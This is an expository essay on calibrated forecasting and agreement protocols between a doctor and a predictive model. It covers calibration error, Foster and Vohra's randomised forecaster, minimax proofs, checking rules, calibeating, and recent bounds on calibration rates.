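# Calibrated Forecasters in Conversation: How Many Exchanged Predictions It Takes to Agree

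## Forecasts, calibration and squared error

In an agreement protocol, two parties with different information about an uncertain outcome take turns announcing forecasts until their forecasts nearly match. Game theorists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s and computer scientists since the 2000s. Much of the recent work is about exchanges between a person and a predictive model.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts from a case like this. A hospital patient may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A diagnostic model has learned from far more patients than any doctor will see, and it uses laboratory results and medical history. The doctor has examined this patient and noticed something that nobody has encoded as data, such as a reaction to touch. Even if the model is more accurate on average, there will be patients for whom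 the doctor should not follow it, and neither the doctor's information nor the model's identifies those patients in advance.

The two sides can rarely pool all their information, though doing so would settle the matter. The model's input may be a long vector of numbers that means nothing to the doctor, and the doctor may be unable to put an impression of the patient into words. Combining one forecast from each side by a fixed rule, such as averaging, is also unreliable, because no such rule improves on the separate forecasts in every situation. The conference tutorial *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) makes both points and then has the two sides exchange forecasts. In its example, one side opens with a forecast of 10 percent for the risk of sepsis, and the other replies with 95 percent. The next three forecasts are 35, 68 and 65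 percent, and the other side accepts the last one.

Five forecasts were enough to reach agreement in that example. An older theory, which grew out of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, gives an upper limit on the number needed before the conversation starts, without requiring knowledge of how much each side knows. It assumes that both sides are ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same probability distribution, which are demanding assumptions for a doctor and a neural network. The newer theory requires only that the forecasts pass certain tests against recorded outcomes.

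### Days and rounds

A single conversation provides no such record. If the doctor and the model settle on 65 percent and the patient develops sepsis, 65 percent was neither right nor wrong. So the theory covers a long series of conversations, one on each day from 1 to T.

On day t a new patient arrives, and each party sees its own facts about the patient. The outcome yₜ is 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not (most of the theory works for any number between 0 and 1). The two parties take turns announcing forecasts, the model in odd rounds and the doctor in even ones. Each forecast is a number between 0 and 1 and may depend on the speaker's own facts, everything either party has announced so far that day, and the whole record of earlier days.

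The conversation stops at the first round whose forecast is within a tolerance ε of the previous one. Both parties then learn yₜ, and the next day begins. With ε = 0.05, the sepsis conversation above stops at round 5, since 0.68 and 0.65 differ by 0.03.

Collina and colleagues assume nothing about where the patients come from. The mix may drift with the seasons, or an adversary may pick the outcomes. They look for a limit K on the number of rounds in a conversation that holds on all but a fraction δ of the days and depends on ε and δ, not on the number or complexity of the facts.

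These rules don't guarantee that a conversation ends. Two parties could repeat 0.2 and 0.8 forever, so any upper limit on its length has to come from a condition on the forecasts.

### Calibration

The condition is a form of calibration, a notion from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events to which the forecaster gives probability 30 percent occur in the long run. More generally, for every value v that a calibrated forecaster uses, the outcomes average v on the days when the forecaster announces v.

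The definition is attractive partly because it uses averages over groups of days, which anyone can compute, rather than a "true" probability of sepsis for each patient. No two patients have exactly the same history, so nobody could estimate such a probability by repetition, and it is not obvious that one exists.

Real forecasters miss by a little, so the theory needs a measure of the miss. Write pₜ for the forecast on day t. For each forecast value v, add up the differences between forecast and outcome over the days with that forecast, and take the absolute value. The calibration error is the total over all values:

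calibration error = Σᵥ | Σ (pₜ − yₜ) over the days with pₜ = v |

This figure is cumulative, so dividing it by T gives the average calibration error per day. Here are ten days of made-up forecasts; we use the last column later.

| Day | Forecast | Sepsis (1 = yes) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
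| 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |

Sorting the days by forecast gives the error:

| Forecast | Days | Sum of forecasts | Sum of outcomes | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 3, 6, 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4, 8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2, 5, 7, 10 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.2 |

The calibration error is 0.4, or 0.04 per day. The forecasts and the outcomes both sum to 5 over the ten days, so the forecaster is exactly right on average. But the forecasts are slightly too low for the patients who seemed safe and slightly too high for those who seemed ill. The calibration error adds the absolute values of these errors, so they don't cancel.

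Some of this error is unavoidable because cases come in whole numbers. Four patients cannot produce 0.8 cases of sepsis, and 0.4 is the smallest error that these ten forecasts could have had. Over a long run, the cumulative error should grow more slowly than the number of days. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who randomises can achieve this whatever the outcomes are.

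The measure can also jump when the forecasts barely change. If the forecast on day 4 moves from 0.5 to 0.501 and the one on day 8 from 0.5 to 0.499, each of those days forms its own group with a gap of 0.499. The total error then jumps from 0.4 to 1.398, although no user would notice the change in the forecasts. In their survey of the field, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) count this sensitivity among the measure's main faults. Some results about conversations therefore use the distance to calibration instead, which is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated.

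### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Calibration matters because it lets someone act on a forecast at face value. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day gives a loss of 0.1, and being without one in the rain gives a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so the sensible rule is to carry it whenever p is at least 0.1.

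If v is a calibrated forecast rather than the true chance, it rains on a fraction v of the days with that forecast. The average loss on those days is 0.1(1 − v) from carrying an umbrella and 0.9v from leaving it, exactly as if v had been the true chance on each of them. The same rule is therefore still the best among rules that depend only on the forecast. The argument works for any set of actions and any payoffs. Conversely, if taking the forecasts at face value is the best policy in every decision problem, the forecasts must be calibrated.

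Trusting an uncalibrated forecaster can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a forecaster announces 5 percent on days when it rains 20 percent of the time. The user leaves the umbrella at home and loses an average of 0.18 a day, instead of the 0.08 they would lose by carrying it. A theorem in the tutorial by Collina and colleagues shows that small errors do limited damage. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the average calibration error is γ, a user who trusts the forecasts does at most 2γ per day worse than they would with any other rule based on those forecasts.

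In medicine, miscalibrated predictions can harm patients. *Calibration* (2019), a paper on clinical prediction models, discusses models that predict whether in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. Such a model may rank couples correctly but greatly overestimate everyone's chances, giving false hope to couples already under strain. Miscalibration can even make a model worse than having none. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026), systematic overestimates of risk can leave patients worse off than if doctors had treated nobody, and systematic underestimates worse off than if doctors had treated everybody.

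### The base-rate forecaster

But calibration alone is a weak requirement. Half the patients in the ten days above developed sepsis, so a forecaster who announced 0.5 every day would have had a calibration error of exactly zero, lower than that of the forecaster in the table, who tried to tell the patients apart. Dawid had already noted that a weather forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, and so he treats calibration as, at most, a minimal property of good forecasts. Simeone (2026), in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that the exact probability given everything observed and the overall frequency, which ignores every observation, are both calibrated.

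The umbrella argument compares rules based only on the forecast, so it is no defense of the base-rate forecaster. If the forecast never changes, following any of these rules means taking the same action every day. The guarantee does not cover a doctor who also wants to use what she learned from examining the patient.

This plain kind of calibration is even weaker for conversations, because it does not limit their length. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 in each of its rounds, every day. The doctor, who can partly tell the patients apart, predicts 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half in every even round. Sepsis follows in 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated in every round, but with ε = 0.05 they never agree.

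The model is at fault because it keeps forecasting 0.5 after receiving a forecast of 0.8, on days when 0.8 is correct. The theory rules this out by requiring forecasts that "remain correct even after conditioning on another communicated forecast" (*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, 2026).

### Squared error and the average outcome

Unlike calibration error, squared error can distinguish the informed doctor from the uninformed model. The squared error of a sequence of forecasts is the sum over days of (pₜ − yₜ)², and dividing by T gives the average per day, which lies between 0 and 1. This average is low only when the forecasts are close to the daily outcomes.

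The last column of the table adds up to a total squared error of 2.02. The base-rate forecaster is off by 0.5 every day, so its total is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Squared error therefore reverses the ranking by calibration error. The forecaster who distinguishes between patients now has the better score, despite being slightly miscalibrated.

The two measures are connected by a short identity. Take any set of n days, and let m be the average outcome on those days. Suppose a forecaster announces the same number c on all of them. Then

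Σ (c − yₜ)² = Σ (m − yₜ)² + n(c − m)²

where both sums run over the n days. To see why, write c − yₜ as (c − m) + (m − yₜ) and square it. Summing over the days produces the two terms on the right and a cross term, 2(c − m) Σ (m − yₜ). Because m is the average of the outcomes, the differences m − yₜ add up to zero, and the cross term vanishes.

The first term on the right does not involve c, and the other term is never negative. The average outcome m is therefore the constant forecast with the least squared error, and any other constant c increases the error by (c − m)² per day. This holds however the outcomes arose and however the set of days was chosen.

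The four days with forecast 0.2 illustrate the identity. Their outcomes average 0.25. A constant forecast of 0.25 would have had a squared error of 0.75 on those days, and the actual forecast had 0.76, a difference of 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. The base-rate forecast of 0.5 would have had 1.00, which is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 more than the minimum. The four days with forecast 0.8 give the same figures by symmetry. Correcting both groups' forecasts to their average outcomes would reduce the total for the ten days from 2.02 to 2.00, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.02 of the squared error. The rest comes from differences in outcome between patients who were given the same forecast.

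Collina and colleagues use the identity to compare each forecast in a conversation with the one it answers. In the endless conversation above, the outcomes average 0.8 on the days when the doctor replies to the model's 0.5 with 0.8. The doctor's forecast therefore has the lowest squared error of any constant forecast on those days, and the model's squared error is higher by 0.3² = 0.09 per day. More generally, if a reply matches the average outcome on some set of days, and the forecast it answers was a constant more than ε away, the reply's squared error is lower by more than ε² per day.

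## Foster and Vohra's forecaster: calibration against any sequence of outcomes

Bayesian forecasters expect to be calibrated. Dawid proved this in 1982 for a forecaster who starts with one probability distribution over all future weather and each day announces the probability of rain tomorrow given everything observed so far. Someone testing these forecasts may select days by any rule, such as "days after a rainy day" or "days with a forecast near 30 percent", provided they decide whether to include each day before seeing that day's weather. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster is certain that the difference between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days among those selected will shrink to zero.

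The proof treats each day's forecast error (outcome minus forecast) as a fair bet, because its expected value under the forecaster's own distribution is zero, whatever happened earlier. The sum of n errors is typically on the order of √n, so their average shrinks to zero as n grows.

Dawid was uneasy about this result. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one who found that it had rained on only 20 percent of the "30 percent" days would want to adjust. A Bayesian cannot make that adjustment, because the original distribution gives lasting miscalibration a probability of zero and already determines the forecast after every possible record. A distribution whose forecasts stay calibrated on every sequence of outcomes would be one way to avoid this problem. Dawid doubted that one existed but did not rule it out.

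### Every deterministic rule fails

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every sequence of outcomes. An adversary could read each forecast x and then set the chance of rain to x + 0.5 if x is at most 0.5, and to 1 − x otherwise. It would then rain 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.3, and 20 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.8. The chance never equals the forecast, so every forecast that the forecaster keeps using is wrong in the long run.

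A simpler adversary, which later authors credit to Oakes and to Dawid's published reply, needs no chance at all. It makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half:

yₜ = 1 if pₜ < ½, and yₜ = 0 if pₜ ≥ ½

On a rainy day the forecast is too low by 1 − pₜ, which is more than ½. On a dry day it is too high by pₜ, which is at least ½. Large daily errors can be harmless for calibration if they cancel among days with the same forecast, but here they never do. All the days with forecast v have the same weather, so their errors all have the same sign. The absolute gaps therefore add up in full:

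calibration error = Σₜ |pₜ − yₜ| ≥ T/2

A forecaster who announces 0.5 every day has a total error of exactly T/2, because it never rains. No forecaster does better, so the average error per day does not fall over time. If the forecasting rule is deterministic, the adversary doesn't need to see the forecasts as they are made. Such a rule turns each past record into one forecast, so anyone who knows the rule can write down the whole bad sequence in advance.

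Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, argues that such sequences are the norm. He uses a weak standard of calibration, which requires only that forecasts be right on average over the days with forecasts below ½ and over the days with forecasts of ½ or more. Mark Schervish had shown in 1985 that every forecasting system fails this standard on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that Bayesian forecasters assign those sequences a total probability of zero.

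Belot measures the size of a set of sequences by topology instead of probability. Two players take turns extending a sequence of rainy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. Topologists call a set of sequences "meagre", or negligible, when the second player can always keep the sequence out of it. The sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, because on each turn the second player can follow the adversary above until the average error on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days reaches at least ¼ in absolute value. The two averages then cannot both settle at zero, whatever the first player does.

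The theorem is sound, but its significance depends heavily on what "typical" means. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated only if half of all days are rainy in the long run. Such sequences are negligible in Belot's sense, yet a fair coin produces one with probability one. Topology and probability thus give different standards for what almost all sequences look like, and a forecaster has no obvious reason to prefer the topological one. Belot mainly objects to the Bayesian's self-assurance, since it is strange for rationality to require certainty of success at a task where, by one respectable standard, nearly every possibility is a failure. The argument also assumes that the forecaster announces a definite probability each day, and Belot notes that forecasters who randomise can win some versions of the game.

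### What randomising changes

By 1991, Foster and Vohra had found that for any ε > 0 there is a randomised forecasting method whose expected calibration error per day is, in the long run, at most ε on every sequence of outcomes. The method needs no knowledge of the weather, and the outcomes may come from an adversary who reacts to everything that has happened so far. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected their paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". It was published in 1998 as *Asymptotic Calibration*.

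Everything depends on who knows what, and when. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, set out the order of play for a single day:

1. The forecaster chooses a probability for each possible forecast, for example one third for 0.3 and two thirds for 0.4.
2. The adversary, who knows the method, the whole past and these probabilities, chooses the chance of rain.
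3. The forecaster draws the forecast, and the weather follows.

Today's draw is the only thing the adversary doesn't know. If it knew that too, it could go back to making it rain whenever the announced number is below one half, and the error would again be at least T/2.

This condition can fail in a hospital. If a doctor hears a high forecast of sepsis and starts treatment early, the outcome depends on the number drawn, and the theorem no longer applies. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gets around this by relaxing the definition of calibration. It groups days with nearby forecasts, using weights that change smoothly, instead of sorting days by exact forecast. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 against the below-one-half adversary. It rains after every 0.499 and never after 0.501, so the ordinary calibration error is about T/2. If the two forecasts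 are grouped together, their average is 0.5, which matches the fraction of days with rain. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can achieve this smoothed calibration on every sequence, even when the outcome responds to the announced forecast.

### Hart's minimax proof

Foster and Vohra's theorem has many proofs. The shortest is probably the one Hart came up with in 1995, at a lecture by Foster. It begins by restricting the forecaster to m evenly spaced values, 1/(2m), 3/(2m) and so on. With m = 10, these are 5, 15, …, 95 percent.

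Suppose the order of play is reversed, so that the adversary must commit to a strategy first and the forecaster may read it. The strategy can involve coin tosses and react to past forecasts, but the forecaster can still work out the chance qₜ of rain today given the record so far.

The forecaster announces the grid value nearest to its probability. No probability is more than 1/(2m) from the grid, so rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the calibration error over T days.

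Even if qₜ is the true chance of rain, luck will keep the weather from matching it exactly. Each difference yₜ − qₜ has an expected value of zero given the past and a variance of at most ¼, and differences on separate days are uncorrelated. Their sum over the n days with a given forecast is therefore typically no larger than ½√n. The total of these bounds over all m forecasts is greatest when the forecaster uses each forecast equally often, T/m times, which gives m × ½√(T/m) = ½√(mT).

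**Choose the grid.** The expected calibration error is at most

T/(2m) + ½√(mT)

The first term is large when the grid is coarse, and the second is large when the grid is fine, because each grid point then has too few days for luck to average out. With m = T^(1/3), each term equals ½T^(2/3), and the total is T^(2/3).

**Restoring the order of play.** So far the forecaster has a good reply to each of the adversary's strategies, but the reply depends on the strategy. The theorem needs a single method that works against all of them. The first claim does not generally imply the second. In Hart's example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 permits the step in games where each side has finitely many strategies and may randomise. This is such a game, because there are T days, m possible forecasts and two kinds of weather.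 The forecaster therefore has one randomised strategy that keeps the expected error at or below T^(2/3) against every adversary.

For 1,000 days and ten forecast values, rounding and luck contribute at most 50 each, so the total is at most 100, or 0.1 per day. Bringing the average down to 0.01 takes a hundred forecast values and a million days. A million daily weather forecasts would take about 2,700 years, though a large hospital system might see a million patients much sooner.

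The calculation cannot be tightened much for a forecaster who honestly rounds the true chance. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, divide the T days into T^(1/3) equal blocks and raise the chance of rain from one block to the next. The honest forecaster uses a new value in each block and accumulates a separate random error for each, for a total of order T^(2/3). Forecasting the overall average every day would give an error of only about √T on the same weather. Honest rounding is therefore not always best, and later work has found methods with an error below order T^(2/3).

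Hart's proof shows that the strategy exists but does not construct it. The obvious method, listing both sides' strategies and solving the game, is impractical because the list is too long. A deterministic strategy must specify a forecast for every possible history. Even if forecasts depend only on past weather, there are 1,023 possible histories over ten days, so with ten forecast values there are 10^1023 strategies.

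### A rule that anyone can run

Foster (1999) gave a much simpler, practical method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*. It randomises only between two neighbouring forecasts, so chance affects just the last digit. Foster and Hart later simplified the method further, and their version is easy to follow with a numerical example.

Suppose the possible forecasts are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value v, the forecaster keeps a running balance, which is the number of rainy days so far among the days with forecast v, minus the number that the forecast implied. The balance is positive if v has been too low and negative if it has been too high. If some value has a balance of zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive balance and the upper with a negative one. The balance of 0 cannot be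 negative and the balance of 1 cannot be positive, so the sign must switch from positive to negative between some two neighbours.

Suppose 0.3 has a balance of +4 and 0.4 has a balance of −2. The forecaster announces 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3, so that the balances cancel on average: 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0. We can see the effect of this choice in how today's weather changes the sum of the squares of all the balances.

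| Weather | Change if the draw is 0.3 | Change if the draw is 0.4 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +6.09 | −2.04 | +0.67 |
| Dry | −2.31 | +1.76 | +0.40 |

The adversary must choose a row without knowing the column, and neither row raises the sum much on average. If it could see the draw, it would pick rain after 0.3 and dry weather after 0.4, and the sum would rise by about 3.2 on average. Foster and Hart show that hedging this way every day keeps the average calibration error small when the grid is fine. A variant that uses average errors instead of balances reduces the calibration error in the long run to half the grid spacing, or 0.05 in this example.

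Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, point out that the forecaster cannot skip the draw and announce the mean of the two values, here about 0.367, because that would be a deterministic rule, and every deterministic rule fails. Gupta and Ramdas remove the need for a draw by having the forecaster announce both values as the ends of a narrow interval. The test then uses whichever end is closer to the outcome, and the error beyond the unavoidable rounding shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

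Foster's own proof relies on David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers. The theorem gives the conditions under which a player can steer the running average of the list into a chosen region. For calibration, the list holds the error at each forecast value, and the region is the set of lists whose errors are all within rounding. Mannor and Stoltz reduce the argument to ten lines and extend it to more than two outcomes, but their forecaster must solve an optimisation problem every day, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes.

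### Calibration on chosen days

A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still miss obvious patterns. In an example from Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, two dry days alternate with two rainy days forever, and the forecaster always gives a 0.5 chance of rain. These forecasts are calibrated overall, on the odd days alone and on the even days alone, even though it always rains after two dry days.

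A stricter tester would separately check the days that follow two dry days. The survey uses the term "checking rule" for any rule that determines, from the record so far, whether the coming day counts. Ehud Lehrer proved that a forecaster can satisfy many checking rules at once. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra then allowed the tester to sort the chosen days by forecast as well. They showed that for any countable list of checking rules, some randomised forecaster is calibrated on all the resulting subsets, whatever the outcomes. A countable list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out.

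The forecaster has to randomise because the test sorts each day by that day's forecast. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) includes a theorem that a deterministic forecaster is enough when the checking rules ignore the current day's forecast. Suppose, for example, that a single rule counts every day, and consider the gap between the number of rainy days so far and the sum of the forecasts. The forecaster can announce 1 when the gap is positive and 0 otherwise. An error then lowers a positive gap by 1 or raises any other gap by 1, so the gap never exceeds 1 in size. These forecasts would be dreadful, but the test cannot penalise them because it lumps all the days together.

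Checking rules make it possible to test forecasts within a conversation. The model receives the doctor's forecast before it replies, so the days on which the doctor has just said 0.8 are a legitimate subset to test. The model in the previous section's endless conversation fails on this subset, because it still predicts 0.5 while the outcomes average 0.8.

*On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a closely related condition, the cross-calibration test of Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart. Several forecasters announce their forecasts at the same time, and the test compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. Unlike in a conversation, the forecasters see each other's forecasts only at the end of the day, too late to respond.

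Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts must agree in the long run if both stay calibrated under a large enough set of checking rules. If one forecaster's predictions keep exceeding the other's by at least 0.1, a tester can select exactly those days. The average outcome on those days cannot match both average forecasts, so at least one forecaster is miscalibrated on them. The values on which the forecasts agree depend on the information they take into account, and a doctor and a diagnostic model start from different information.

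### Passing the test without knowing anything

The forecaster in the example with balances uses only its record of past forecasts and outcomes. It chooses forecasts so that new errors offset old ones, which Foster and Hart call "backcasting". So a good calibration record does not show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

Adding checking rules does not fully fix this. Foster and Vohra explain in their survey that with a countable list of rules, the forecaster will at some distant point be able to look back and find the forecasts consistent with past outcomes. Knowing whether the forecasts will be right from now on requires a stronger property, called merging, which corresponds to passing every checking rule, not only a countable list.

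Other tests have the same problem as calibration. The survey restates a theorem of Sandroni's about any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The theorem shows that someone who knows nothing can also pass the test with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again reverses the order of play. If Nature had to announce its probabilities first, the ignorant forecaster could copy them and pass, and a minimax theorem turns this into one strategy that works against every sequence. Keeping the test secret does not help, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. The idea is older than calibration theory. Vovk (2018), in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, traces it to a 1976 result by Leonid Levin, who showed that for any test of randomness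 there is a forecast that passes it on every outcome.

One reply is to compare forecasters instead of testing them alone. Suppose it rains every other day. An informed forecaster alternates between 100 and 0 percent, and an ignorant one always says 50. Both are calibrated. But cross-calibration checks the outcomes for each pair of forecasts, and the ignorant forecaster fails at once because it always rains when the pair is 100 and 50.

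Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, propose judging expertise by squared error instead. As the previous section showed, only part of the squared error comes from miscalibration, and the rest is low only for forecasters who can tell rainy days from dry ones. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 75 percent on rainy days and 25 percent on dry ones is clearly more worth listening to than one who always says 50 percent. The first is miscalibrated but has a squared error of 0.0625 per day, while the second is calibrated but has a squared error of 0.25.

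The error from miscalibration is easy to remove. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the average outcome on earlier days that had the same forecast. After one rainy day and one dry day, "75" becomes 100 and "25" becomes 0, and the squared error drops to zero. They prove that on any sequence this correction reduces the average squared error by the part due to miscalibration, up to an amount that vanishes over time. They call this "calibeating". The correction is deterministic, so the corrected forecasts need not be calibrated themselves, but a randomised version achieves both calibration and the reduction in error. An expert can therefore gain calibration without losing expertise, but the correction does not help the forecaster who always says 50.

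The other defence treats calibration as a guarantee to whoever uses the forecasts, rather than as a way to certify experts. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart point out that if forecasts are calibrated, a traveller can use the same rule for carrying an umbrella in every city, without studying the local forecaster's habits. Calibration also matters when people forecast one another's behaviour. Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that if players in a repeated game respond to calibrated forecasts of one another's moves, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no player gains by deviating.

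This second defence seems to me the right one for conversations, where the aim is to limit how long two parties can disagree. It doesn't depend on where their forecasts come from, and it also means that two parties who know nothing may agree very quickly on a base rate.

Foster and Hart also describe what happened at a large online retailer that lacked this guarantee. Its old forecasting model was not calibrated, and the team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the retailer switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the team stopped correcting for the old model's errors.

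## How fast calibration error can shrink

A hospital that wants short conversations between its doctors and its model needs the forecasts to be calibrated after a realistic number of patients, not just in the long run. The theory tests each party's forecasts separately for each round and each narrow range of forecasts the other party has just made, so each test covers only some of the days.

Collina and colleagues show that if a party's calibration error over T days grows no faster than T^α, their limit on the length of conversations applies after roughly (1/(δε²))^((2−α)/(1−α)) days. Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the fraction of days on which the limit may fail. The outer exponent is 4 when α = 2/3, the rate in Hart's proof, and 3 when α = 1/2. Ignoring constant factors, setting ε = δ = 0.1 gives a trillion days in the first case and a billion in the second. These worst-case figures are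 both too large to be practical sample sizes, but they show how strongly the required time depends on α.

### Errors that the forecaster cannot repair

For two decades after Foster and Vohra's paper, the best lower bound on calibration error came from tossing coins. If a fair coin decides the weather and the forecaster announces 0.5 every day, the number of rainy days in 10,000 differs from 5,000 by about 40 on average. Over T days, this difference grows in proportion to √T. Together with the upper bound of T^(2/3), this placed the true rate between T^(1/2) and T^(2/3).

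Raising the lower bound is hard because forecasters can repair old errors. In an example from Qiao and Valiant, a coin decides the weather for 100 days, then it rains for 100 days, and then it stays dry for 100. Suppose the forecaster says 0.5 throughout the first stretch and only 45 of those days are rainy, five too few. The forecaster knows that rain comes next but says 0.5 for ten more days. Each of these days reduces the shortfall by half a day, so exactly half of the 110 days with a forecast of 0.5 are rainy. From then on the forecaster says 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry days, and the calibration error for all 300 days is zero.

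An adversary can prevent this by "sidestepping". If it has rained too often on the days with forecast 0.5, only days with a lower chance of rain can cancel that error, so the adversary raises the chance to 0.75. After some days at 0.75, it moves to 0.625 or 0.875, depending on the direction of the error at 0.75. Halving the range each time keeps the forecaster from cancelling any error, but after about log T moves the remaining range is so narrow that the forecaster can use a single value for all of it. Qiao and Valiant's adversary gives up some errors to create many more.

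The adversary can also stop early, once the calibration error is large. It then makes every remaining day rainy if most of the error comes from more rain than forecast, and dry if most of it comes from less. No forecast can reduce that part of the error, so at least half of the total remains at the end.

### A game of plus and minus signs

Qiao and Valiant turn this contest into a board game. The board is a row of n empty cells, which represent forecast values in increasing order. In each round, the adversary points to an empty cell, and the forecaster puts a plus in it (too much rain at this value) or a minus (too little). The forecaster can also erase any plus to the right of that cell and any minus to its left, because days with a lower chance of rain can cancel an excess of rain at a higher forecast value, and vice versa. The signs left at the end are the errors the forecaster could not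 correct. Qiao and Valiant found a way for the adversary to preserve enough signs to force a calibration error of order T^0.528, the first lower bound above √T.

In their game, the adversary can use each cell only once. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, let the adversary return to a cell whose sign the forecaster has erased. With this change, a good strategy for either player gives a bound on calibration error. Dagan and colleagues prove that the adversary cannot always preserve a fixed fraction of n signs in n rounds. If it could, the classical rate of T^(2/3) would be essentially optimal. The forecaster can hold the number of preserved signs to order n^(1−η) for some small η > 0, which reduces the calibration error to order T^(2/3 − η/18).

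The forecaster's strategy splits the row in half and plays a smaller version of the same game in each half, splitting those halves in turn. If the adversary divides its moves very unevenly between the halves, the number of remaining signs is easy to bound. If it goes back and forth, each visit to the right half erases the minuses in the left half, and each visit to the left half erases the pluses in the right half. The difficult case is when the adversary uses the left half heavily and then moves to the right half for good. That move erases all the minuses on the left, so the forecaster has room for more minuses on the right and favors them there, which leaves fewer pluses. In each case, every level of splitting lowers the bound by a constant factor, and over many levels these reductions combine to give a smaller power of n.

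Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an adversary that chooses all the weather before seeing any forecasts. They left η unspecified, so for two years the exponent 2/3 was known to be improvable, but no one had given a specific smaller one. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave an exponent of 0.662942288. They replaced a four-phase strategy for the sign game with a two-phase one, simple enough for a numerical search over its parameters, and found a more efficient way to turn it into a forecaster.

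The bounds below leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Source | Bound on calibration error | Value for a million days |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | at least T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| Qiao and Valiant | at least T^0.528 | 1,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | at least T^0.54389 | 1,800 |
| Dai and Fishelson | at most T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Foster and Vohra | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The gap between 0.544 and 0.663 is still wide, and the gain over the classical rate is tiny in practice. Dagan and colleagues' proof ends with the same minimax step as Hart's, so it does not provide a method that anyone could run. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a forecaster that beats the classical rate in feasible computing time.

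### Distance to calibration

Conversations can avoid this problem because they do not need such a strict measure. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, and it rains after every 0.49 and never after 0.51. The calibration error is 0.51T, yet a total adjustment of only 0.01T would change every forecast to 0.5 and make the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

Practitioners often try to deal with this by sorting forecasts into bins of equal width. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use a similar example to show how arbitrary the result can be. With an odd number of bins, 0.49 and 0.51 share the middle bin and the error vanishes, but with an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error returns to about half a unit per day. They also cite experiments in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models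 looked better calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor instead. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, adapt the definition to a sequence of days:

distance to calibration = the minimum of Σₜ |pₜ − qₜ| over all sequences q that are perfectly calibrated for the same outcomes

For the alternating forecaster, the distance is at most 0.01T. Moving the forecasts by a total of x changes the distance by at most x, so the measure no longer jumps when the forecasts change slightly.

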